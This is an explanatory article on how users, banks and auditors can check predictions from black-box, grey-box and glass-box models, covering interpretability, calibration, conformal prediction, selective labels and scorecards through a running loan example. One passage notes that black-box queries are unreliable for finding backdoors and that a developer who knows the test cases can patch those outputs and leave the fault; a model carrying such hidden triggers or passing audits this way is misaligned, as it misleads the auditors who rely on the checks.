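# What users can verify about predictions from black-box, grey-box and glass-box models

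## The three classes of model and the six questions a user can ask

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from past examples instead of from a programmer. Banks use such models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, hospitals to read scans, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. People who have to act on an output, or live with it, may want to check it first. How much they can check depends a good deal on the kind of model. People commonly sort models into glass boxes, which a person can read from end to end; black boxes, which show only inputs and outputs; and grey boxes, which lie in between. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI, and the international standards body ISO has a technical specification on its methods (ISO, 2025).

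### Models and predictions

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives a definition that fits most of the models in this field. A record *x* lists the facts about one case. A predictor *b* is a function that takes the record and returns an output, *b*(*x*) = *ŷ*. Another function, the learner, takes a table of past cases with known outcomes and returns *b*. Running the learner is called training. To find out how good *b* is, developers hold back some of the past cases as test data and count how often *ŷ* matches the true outcome *y*.

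A prediction is the model's output for one case, whether or not it concerns the future. For example, a model makes a prediction when it labels an email "spam" or names the bird in a photograph.

A hypothetical applicant for a bank loan made two late payments in the past year, has debts at 45% of income and has spent one year in the current job. From these facts, the bank's model computes a 73% risk of default, meaning failure to repay. The bank has chosen to refuse anyone whose risk is above 50%, so it refuses this applicant. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the approval or refusal of a loan as the system's output. When checking a decision, however, it helps to separate the model's risk estimate from the bank's limit, because an applicant can dispute either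 one.

### Glass, black and grey boxes

A glass box, also called a white box or an inherently interpretable model, is a model whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Guidotti and colleagues find that the literature recognises a small set of these: decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions; lists of if-then rules; and linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Logistic regression, a linear model that converts the sum into a probability, is common in lending.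 *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses it and cites interpretability as a reason. Scorecards, which add up whole-number points, and additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, are also glass boxes.

With a black box, the user can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. The usual example is a deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers of small units, each computing a weighted sum of the outputs from the layer before. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are deep neural networks. A random forest is also a black box. It combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and although a patient reader could follow any one tree, following all of them is impractical.

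A grey box is a model in which a person can read only some of the steps. For example, an engineer might combine a known physical formula with a neural network that supplies the part the formula leaves out. In another design, a network turns an X-ray into a few named findings, or compares it with stored examples, and then a short, readable formula produces the diagnosis.

### Access and understanding

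Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that is proprietary. People often treat these two cases as one, but they need different remedies.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral put the weights of its largest language model online on 29 October 2026. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training, and Mistral says this model has one trillion of them. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model and inspect every weight. However, reading them at one per second would take about 31,700 years, and each weight means almost nothing by itself.

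In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for certifying machine-learning products, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) object to calling such networks black boxes. They consider "glass boxes" more accurate because one can look inside and reproduce every operation, but they concede that the operations interact in ways too complex for a human to comprehend the decision as a whole. They use "glass" to mean that the operations are accessible, while most of the literature uses it to mean that a person can understand the model.

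The owner of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, keeps its formula secret. Rudin concludes from the documentation that the model would be interpretable if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore a black box to the defendant and the judge, but probably a glass box to the company's staff. Publishing the formula would largely solve that problem, whereas publishing Mistral's model has not made it easier to follow.

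Access still matters a lot to specialists. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify audits solely by the auditor's level of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study outputs. White-box access lets the auditor also inspect the weights and internal signals and retrain the model, which allows much more powerful searches for faults. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor with all of this may learn a lot about a network's weaknesses and still be unable to follow a single prediction through it.

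The grey class suffers most from the double meaning. For Casper and colleagues, grey-box access is limited access to the inner workings, for instance to the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. Yue (2024), in *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution*, reports two definitions by construction: a combination of black-box and white-box models, such as a neural network with a linear regression, or a neural network joined to a model based on scientific theory. Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction*, call a model grey if someone can explain the connections from input to output even though the model is not fully transparent. That seems loose enough to admit almost any black box with an explanation attached. (They also limit white-box models to linear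 associations, which is a mistake: the rule list above is not linear.)

The definition by readable steps is the most useful for someone with a single prediction, but it matters where the readable step is. If a system averages a neural network and a linear regression, the user can read only the regression, which accounts for half of the result. When everything passes through a readable final formula, the user can redo the calculation by hand and only has to question the formula's inputs.

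### Lipton's three levels

Understanding comes in degrees too. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
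- Algorithmic transparency applies to training. People understand the learning procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution even on new data.

| Model | Can a person work through all of it? | Does each part have a meaning? | Can anyone prove what training will arrive at? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression with a few named inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
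| Short rule list or shallow decision tree | Yes | Yes, with plain inputs | Depends on the algorithm |
| Deep decision tree | One path at a time | Yes, with plain inputs | Depends on the algorithm |
| Linear model with thousands of engineered inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Deep neural network | No | Often the inputs, not the weights | No |

Simulatability depends mostly on size. Lipton argues that a huge linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a neural network with a single unit as simulatable, but not a very long rule list. Researchers who want a readable model cap its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of the ordinary decision trees it compares and includes GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for provably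 minimal trees. A tree twelve questions deep can contain 4,095 questions, but a user only has to follow the twelve that apply to a given applicant.

Decomposability fails when developers build the inputs from such elaborate combinations of the raw data that they have no plain meaning. Even when the inputs have a plain meaning, a weight can be interpreted only relative to the other inputs. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses additive models as its example of models that are mostly decomposable.

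Some entries are "depends on the algorithm" because, as Rudin points out, only some algorithms guarantee a good overall result. Common methods for growing trees and rule lists add one condition at a time and offer no such guarantee. But CORELS, the algorithm that produced the arrest rules above, proves that its list is the best available for a stated trade-off between errors and length.

Later authors changed the third level. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates algorithmic transparency with nearest-neighbour models, which give a new case the label of the most similar past case. In this example, transparency concerns how the model reaches an output and has little to do with training. The 2019 survey adopts a similar reading and concludes that the levels nest, so that any simulatable model also has the other two properties. This does not follow from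 Lipton's definitions, because a person can work through a tiny neural network with pencil and paper and still have no proof that training found the best weights. The difference matters little to the loan applicant, since algorithmic transparency gives some assurance about what the bank will get when it retrains the model next year, but almost none about this year's 73%.

### The six questions

Faced with the refusal, the applicant could ask six different things.

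1. Origin: did this model produce this output from this input? The bank may have run an outdated version, or a clerk may have typed 45% for 35%. Such slips add up. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error.

2. Reasons: which inputs led to the prediction, and how? The "how" is easy to lose. Rudin discusses heat maps that mark the parts of a photograph that mattered to a classifier. For one picture, the map for "Siberian husky" and the map for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

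3. Sensitivity: what would change the prediction? Perhaps debts at 35% of income would bring the risk under the limit. An answer describes the model and may say little about the borrower. Lipton observes that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting larger credit lines, which leaves their ability to repay where it was.

4. Soundness: is the rule sensible for this case? Rudin recounts how a network for reading X-rays turned out to depend on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine and not the state of the patient. A rule can also be reasonable in general and miss the case at hand. One year in a job may be a fair warning sign for most borrowers and irrelevant for someone who moved to a safer post.

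5. Reliability: how often are such predictions right? If the bank's figures are calibrated, about 73 in every 100 applicants with a score of 73% default. A good deal depends on what counts as "such". Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, imagine a system that predicts which of 1,000 students will fail an exam. It is right about 930 of them. But it predicts failure for 80 students, of whom only 30 fail, so a teacher who receives a warning should expect it to be right 37.5% of the time.

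6. Correctness: is this one right? Even with perfect calibration, 27 of those 100 applicants would repay, and the score does not tell the bank which ones. Kieser and colleagues make the same point about the teacher, who has to decide about one student and has only averages to go on. Lending adds a further difficulty. Once the bank refuses, there is no loan, and nobody will ever observe whether this applicant would have repaid it.

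### Faithful explanations and correct predictions

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did, whether or not the prediction is right. Phillips and colleagues call faithfulness "explanation accuracy" and the correctness of the prediction "decision accuracy". Guidotti and colleagues define measures for a similar distinction when a simple model *c* stands in for a black box *b*. Accuracy is the share of cases in which *b*(*x*) = *y*, the true outcome, and fidelity is the share in which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*). Fidelity doesn't depend on the true outcome, so a stand-in can have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong half the time.

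Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that the two late payments were the main reason for the refusal. The applicant could receive this same letter in two different cases. In the first, the model did arrive at 73% mainly because of the late payments, but they were late because of a hospital stay and the applicant would have repaid the loan in full, so the explanation is faithful but the prediction is wrong. In the second, the model's output rested mainly on the debts and the bank's explanation software picked out the late payments by mistake, but the applicant would have defaulted, so the prediction is right even though the explanation is unfaithful.

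High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness either. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history without using race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the American data, a stand-in model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that uses race. Someone who took that rule as an explanation of the original model would wrongly conclude that it predicts an arrest because the person is black.

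A convincing explanation doesn't help users much either. Lipton warns that developers who adjust explanations until people are satisfied may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton cites college admissions as a human precedent, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

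## Checking a prediction from inputs and outputs alone

A person who cannot follow a model's calculation can still compare its past outputs with what happened afterwards, which mainly tests its reliability. They can also alter the inputs and see how the output changes, which mainly tests its sensitivity. The first check requires data on other people's outcomes, and the second requires permission to query the model repeatedly. An applicant refused by a bank rarely has either, so the bank, a regulator or an outside auditor has to do most of the checking.

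### The track record

The easiest check is to write down each prediction before anyone knows the outcome, then count how many came true. Every prediction has to go on the list, because a vendor who picks the cases can make almost any model look good. Assume for now that the bank lent to everyone during a trial period, so it knows how each loan ended, and that it counts any risk above 50% as a prediction of default.

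Suppose the model was right about 90 of 100 applicants. Its true rate, meaning the share it would get right over a very long run of similar applicants, need not be 90%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p̂* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases. The factor 1.96 makes the interval contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

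| Right predictions | Compatible true rates |
| --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval around a measured accuracy takes about four times as many cases. If a bank tests two products on 100 loans each, and one gets 90 right and the other 86, the bank has no good reason yet to prefer either.

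Users also need a baseline to judge the rate. If nine in ten borrowers repay, a program that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90% of the time without using any inputs.

### Calibration

If the bank only counts right answers, the applicant's 73% risk of default is treated the same as a 51% or a 99%. To check the percentage itself, the bank has to test whether stated risks match observed default rates.

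*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines perfect calibration as E[*Y* | *Z*] = *Z*, where *Z* is the predicted probability and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Few applicants share exactly the same score, so analysts group cases with similar scores into bins and compare the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed rate. The figures below are invented and describe a trial with 1,000 loans.

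| Stated risk | Loans | Average stated risk | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 400 | 10% | 48 | 12% | 2 points |
| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 80 | 32% | 2 points |
| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 81 | 54% | 4 points |
| 60–80% | 120 | 70% | 96 | 80% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 80 | 90% | 76 | 95% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

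ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |observedₖ − statedₖ|

In this table it comes to 3.5 percentage points. The applicant's score falls in the fourth row, where the predicted and observed default rates differ most. In that row, 96 of 120 loans defaulted. The Wilson interval for that rate is 72% to 86%, which excludes the stated 70%, so the applicant's 73% is probably too low, if anything.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths, and warns that the result depends heavily on that choice. Wide bins can hide errors. If applicants with a score of 45% default 55% of the time, and applicants with a score of 55% default 45% of the time, a bin with equal numbers of both shows no gap between the predicted and actual default rates. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent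 error but not raise it.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because chance can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In a bin of 20 loans, a perfectly calibrated risk of 70% will typically differ from the observed rate by about 8 percentage points. In the same paper's analysis of tests for miscalibration, quadrupling the number of bins halves the signal-to-noise ratio. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that a squared version of the binned error is statistically biased, but that the bias becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the number of cases. With a few hundred outcomes, five or ten bins are about as many as the data can support.

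A model can be well calibrated without being useful. In the trial, 381 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. A model that gave everyone a risk of 38.1% would be perfectly calibrated on these loans but would not help the bank choose between applicants.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to replace a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It treats the model as a black box. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

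1. Choose the error rate α that is acceptable, for example 10%.
2. Set aside *n* cases with known outcomes that played no part in training, for example 99 loans.
3. Give each case a score for how badly the model did. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A borrower with a stated risk of 20% scores 0.20 after repaying and 0.80 after defaulting.
4. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 loans and 10% allowed error, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Call the 90th smallest score *q*.
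5. For a new case, keep every outcome whose score would be at most *q*.

Suppose *q* is 0.78. For the applicant, "default" scores 0.27 and "repay" scores 0.73. Both scores are below *q*, so both labels stay in the set, and at the 90% level the user cannot tell from the model's output whether this applicant would repay. If *q* were 0.65, only "default" would remain.

The proof assumes that the applicant and the 99 past borrowers are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. The applicant's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it is any good. A bad model produces large or uninformative sets, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores would satisfy the guarantee.

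The 90% is an average over both possible draws of the 99 loans and new applicants. For a single draw, the long-run share of sets that contain the truth will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%.

The bigger difficulty for the applicant is that the guarantee holds only on average over people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals contain the true value on average over all patients. These intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

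A guarantee for each individual would solve this, but Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, had already proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. For a numerical outcome, a method that gave such a guarantee for every possible population would need intervals of infinite expected length. This is because people with exactly this applicant's record might behave quite differently from people with almost the same record, and past data contain too few exact matches to rule that out.

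Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the truth. A crude way to meet this requirement is to give everybody 99.5% intervals. Even if all the failures fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it must work for all such subgroups and all populations.

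### Guarantees for chosen subgroups

The procedure can guarantee coverage within particular groups if someone names them in advance. The bank could run it separately on applicants under 25 and take the 90th smallest of 99 scores from that group alone. This gets awkward when groups overlap, as with applicants who are both under 25 and self-employed. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlapping groups with a threshold that depends on all the groups a person belongs to. The randomised version of the method gives exactly the chosen coverage in every group on the list. Without randomisation, coverage in a group can exceed the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of *n* + 1 and that group's share of the population, where *n* is the number of held-out cases. With five groups, 999 held-out cases and a group that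 makes up a tenth of applicants, the limit is 5 percentage points.

Calibrating separately for each group can make coverage worse when groups are small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts brain and cognitive measurements up to four years ahead in two Alzheimer's cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, and puts conformal bands around the forecasts. Bands calibrated on everyone met their target overall but fell short in 44% of the high-risk subgroups. In the 400-person cohort, for example, 90% bands around one of the two models' forecasts held for only 82.5% of visits by patients with severe dementia ratings. Separate calibration corrected some of these gaps but left 71% of the subgroups short of the target. If a subgroup has only *n* past patients, a band as wide as their largest error covers the next patient with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is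 83% for five patients, even if the target is 95%.

The repair pools errors from several rounds of training and testing, and keeps each subgroup's band at least as wide as the general one. It brought 91% of the subgroups up to target. Bands became wider where errors were large, reaching about twice the general width for the severe dementia group at the 90% level. For patients who had both a genetic risk factor and severe ratings, coverage stayed near 91% against a target of 95%, with only about 12 such patients to calibrate on.

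Group calibration has other drawbacks. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, point out that it can require sensitive attributes, and that protecting the hardest group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone. Their alternative keeps the overall guarantee. In their experiments, it reduced the gaps between subgroups, and its prediction sets were similar in size to those of competing methods or smaller.

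Stated probabilities can meet a similar standard. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to roughly match observed rates within every sufficiently large group of a specified kind, including among group members with similar scores. For the applicant, this would mean checking whether 73% is also about right for people with similar scores who recently changed jobs.

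### Guarantees when the population changes

If the bank launches an app that attracts younger borrowers, new applicants are no longer exchangeable with the 99 held-out ones, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the software still outputs 90% sets.

The easier case is covariate shift, in which the mix of applicants changes but people with a given record still default as often as they used to. The bank can weight each held-out score by how much more common that kind of applicant has become. If applicants under 25 made up 10% of the held-out cases and now make up 30% of applicants, each of their scores counts three times, and everyone else's counts 0.78 times. This restores the average guarantee if the bank knows the correct weights. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, users normally have to estimate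 them, and unweighted intervals can contain the truth less often than promised.

Weighting does not help if a recession makes the same debts riskier than before. Several methods try to cope with such changes, and they differ in what they need from the new population:

- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, need only new inputs, without outcomes. The model's own guesses stand in for the missing labels. They derive a lower limit on coverage, provided that the shift is bounded, and in image tests their method reduced the loss of coverage at the price of larger sets.
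- Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, need a small number of new cases with outcomes. They use some of them to train a second model that predicts when the first will be wrong.
- Online methods need a steady stream of outcomes and adjust the threshold as these arrive. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), they can handle arbitrary and unknown shifts, but they guarantee coverage only on average over the stream. A terrible month for borrowers can therefore disappear in a good year.

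Prediction sets can be right at the promised rate on average but much less often on the inputs where a classifier is least reliable. Zhou and colleagues tested a classifier trained on clean photographs on a mix in which 10% of the images had badly degraded contrast. Ordinary conformal sets, recalibrated on this mix, contained the right label 90% of the time, as promised, but only 44% of the time on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The second model raised that figure to 86%, but the average set for those images grew from 3.4 labels to 8.2 out of a possible ten, which makes it useful mainly as a warning to ignore the classifier.

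### Probing with changed inputs

None of these figures shows what the applicant could have done differently. To find that out, someone has to resubmit the record with an input changed.

The tester can start by resubmitting the unchanged record. If the output is no longer 73%, the bank has changed the model, the stored inputs differ from the submitted ones, or the model has a random component. Any later comparison would then be hard to interpret. If the output is the same, the tester can find where the decision changes by repeatedly halving the range between a refused value and a granted one. The bank refuses the loan with debts at 45% of income and grants it at 35%, so the tester tries 40% (refused), 37% (granted), 38% (granted) and 39% (refused). At 38%, the risk is exactly 50%, and the bank refuses only people whose risk is above 50%. The statement "with debts at 38% of income, you would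 have received the loan" is a counterfactual explanation.

The search can also show the applicant that a typing error decided the case, such as a clerk entering 45% instead of 35%. However, halving works only if the predicted risk never falls as debts rise, which may not be true of a black box. Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations. In some models, one fewer late payment or two more years in the job would not reverse a refusal alone, but both together would. The search also assumes that the model answering the queries is the one that made the original decision, which the applicant cannot prove from queries alone.

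Probing can also expose an unsound rule. An auditor might change only the applicant's postcode or first name and see whether the predicted risk changes. If it does, that is strong evidence of a problem, but an unchanged prediction is only weak evidence that there is none. Casper and colleagues warn that systems can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in their reasoning.

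The number of possible inputs sets a harder limit on what users can check. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs can receive 2³⁰ different records, or about 1.07 billion. A program that sent 1,000 queries a second could try them all in 12 days. With 60 such inputs, it would need about 37 million years. Most real records also contain amounts, dates or free text, which add many more possibilities.

Testers therefore have to sample. If an auditor tries 10,000 random combinations of the 30 inputs and finds no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that faults affect fewer than about 0.03% of combinations. Some 320,000 combinations could still be faulty. Random combinations may also look nothing like real applicants, and an auditor who picks realistic ones will tend to find the faults that people already expect. Casper and colleagues point out that results therefore depend on how evaluators design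 their inputs, and that queries are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs on those cases and leave the fault in place.

### Signs that a check has failed

All checks against a track record assume that the new case resembles the old ones. The crudest test is to look for similar past cases. If the trial included nobody with both debts above 40% of income and less than two years in the job, the bank's figures for "such applicants" are based on people who lacked at least one of those traits.

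A more formal test ranks the case by strangeness. The bank chooses a score, such as the distance to the most similar other record, and computes it for the applicant and the 99 past borrowers. *WATCH* (2025), which presents a method for monitoring models in use, defines the conformal p-value as the fraction of these scores that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. An applicant stranger than all 99 past borrowers gets a p-value of 1/100. One ordinary applicant in a hundred will also get a value this low, so a single low value proves little, but a run of them suggests that the population has changed.

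The bank can detect this kind of drift as soon as the applications arrive. A change in how people with the same record repay takes longer to detect, because the bank has to wait for loans to end, and small samples delay detection further. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% and the bank learns 100 outcomes a month, a typical month's interval will run from 77% to 91%, which still includes the old rate. Pooling several months of outcomes narrows the interval, but the bank continues to make decisions during those months.

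The most serious failure, which researchers call the problem of selective labels, can leave the record looking excellent. Outside the trial, the bank lends only to people with a stated risk of 50% or less, so it never learns how the others would have behaved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The paper also cites research in which tests of lending models on approved applicants misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

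Under the bank's normal rule, the last two rows of the invented trial's calibration table would be empty, and those rows contain the two largest gaps. The bank would see the 2-point errors in the two lowest bins but miss the 10-point error around the applicant's score. Conformal prediction has the same flaw if the held-out cases are all accepted borrowers, because a refused applicant is not exchangeable with them.

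The missing outcomes for rejected applicants can be estimated, but this is hard to do well. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities between groups on accepted people alone, and considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. In lending, though, that second model would usually have to learn from accepted borrowers too. Weighting the accepted clients has a similar weakness, because the reweighted sample still includes nobody from the types of applicant the lender always rejected, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues note in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). Estimation is also harder when loan officers overrule the score because of something the model does not record, such as a court judgment for debt.

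Kozodoi and colleagues had unusual data on real loans that a lender had approved at random, so they could test corrections on borrowers who represented all applicants. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants to train a better model improved results only modestly. They had more success correcting the model's evaluation. Their method uses prior estimates of how likely the rejected applicants were to default to draw many possible sets of outcomes, then averages the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together across those sets. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

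The result still depends on the prior estimates, which the bank can check directly only by lending to people it would normally refuse. This is expensive because, if the 73% figure is right, the bank should expect 73 defaults from lending to 100 people like this applicant.

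## Checking a prediction by working through a glass-box model

Someone who queries a black box learns how it handles the records they submit and has to guess about the rest. With a glass box, anyone who has the rule can work out the prediction for every possible record. Suppose the bank replaces its black box with a three-line scorecard and prints it on the refusal letter:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
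| --- | --- |
| Two or more late payments in the past year | 2 |
| Debts above 40% of income | 1 |
| Three or more years in the current job | −1 |

Risk of default = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points − 2)))

As before, the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%.

### A scorecard worked by hand

The applicant made two late payments (2 points), has debts equal to 45% of income (1 point) and has spent one year in the job (no deduction), for a total of 3 points. Since exp(−1) is 0.368, the risk is 1/1.368, or 73%, the same figure the black box gave.

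At 2 points, default and repayment are equally likely. Each further point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.72. Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, so a short table covers everything the model can do:

| Late payments | Debts | Years in job | Points | Risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two or more | Above 40% | Under three | 3 | 73% | Refuse |
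| Two or more | Above 40% | Three or more | 2 | 50% | Lend |
| Two or more | 40% or less | Under three | 2 | 50% | Lend |
| Two or more | 40% or less | Three or more | 1 | 27% | Lend |
| None or one | Above 40% | Under three | 1 | 27% | Lend |
| None or one | Above 40% | Three or more | 0 | 12% | Lend |
| None or one | 40% or less | Under three | 0 | 12% | Lend |
| None or one | 40% or less | Three or more | −1 | 5% | Lend |

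The applicant can now see the exact reasons for the refusal. The late payments contributed two of the three points and the debts contributed one. Sensitivity is just as easy to check. Reducing debts to 40% of income would bring the risk down to 50% and reverse the refusal, and so would two more years in the job. (The black box had its limit at 38%, which a tester could find only by repeated queries.) The late payments count for twice as much as the debts, but the refusal depends equally on both, because removing either one would reverse it. A letter that named the late payments as the main reason would be faithful but would leave out the easiest remedy, which is to reduce the debts.

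To check whether the prediction came from this scorecard, the applicant can redo the sum. A different result proves that something went wrong, such as a clerk typing 45% for 35%. A matching result is weaker evidence, because the scorecard has only five possible outputs and another model could easily produce the same one.

The applicant can inspect the scorecard to judge whether its reasoning is sound, though this takes some knowledge of lending. The scorecard treats debts at 41% of income the same as debts at 90%, which seems crude, and it ignores why someone changed jobs. The applicant can't check its reliability by working through the arithmetic. Only a track record can show whether 73 in 100 people with 3 points default, and under this rule the bank lends to none of them. The arithmetic also can't show whether this particular applicant would repay.

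Rudin traces scorecards back to at least 1928, when a model for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone can follow that model and therefore see what is wrong with it.

Doctors have written hundreds of scorecards by hand, but choosing good points is hard. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quicker but tends to produce inaccurate scorecards. An algorithm called RiskSLIM searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the set of points that best fits past cases, with a penalty for every line it uses. Rudin prints one of its scorecards, which uses five lines to predict the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison.

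### Rule lists and decision trees

The bank could state its refusals even more briefly by saying that it refuses applicants who have two or more late payments, debts above 40% of income and less than three years in the job, and lends to everyone else. In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the case. In a decision tree, each case follows one path to an end point, called a leaf.

Readers can see the reasons for a prediction, and what might change it, faster with rules than with a scorecard. The reasons are the conditions on the path the case followed. If one of them were not met, the case would take a different path, which the reader would have to follow to see whether the prediction changes. However, a rule that gives only a decision doesn't show how likely the outcome is. An applicant with a 51% chance of default and one with a 99% chance get the same "refuse". Many trees therefore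 report the share of past cases at each leaf that had the predicted outcome. This also gives the reader some evidence about reliability, though it may be weak. If ten past borrowers reached the leaf and seven defaulted, the Wilson interval for the true default rate runs from 40% to 89%.

To keep lists short, CORELS, the algorithm behind the three arrest rules quoted earlier, looks for the list that minimises

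share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin notes that older methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list for the data from Broward County, Florida. On those data, the list's false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

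### Additive models

A scorecard jumps at 40% of income because it allows only whole points and a few cut-offs. An additive model draws a curve for each input instead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The function *g* converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for input *x*ⱼ. The model is a logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and a scorecard if every curve changes only in whole-number steps.

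Some effects depend on two inputs at once. In Caruana and colleagues' data on pneumonia, for example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The model can include such effects as pairwise terms:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

A reader can inspect each pairwise term as a heat map. The best-known program for fitting these models is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which builds its curves out of very small decision trees:

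1. Start by giving everyone the average risk.
2. Take one input, such as debts, and fit a small tree that uses only that input to the errors that remain. Add a small fraction of its output to the model.
3. Do the same for the next input, and keep cycling through all of them, often for thousands of rounds.
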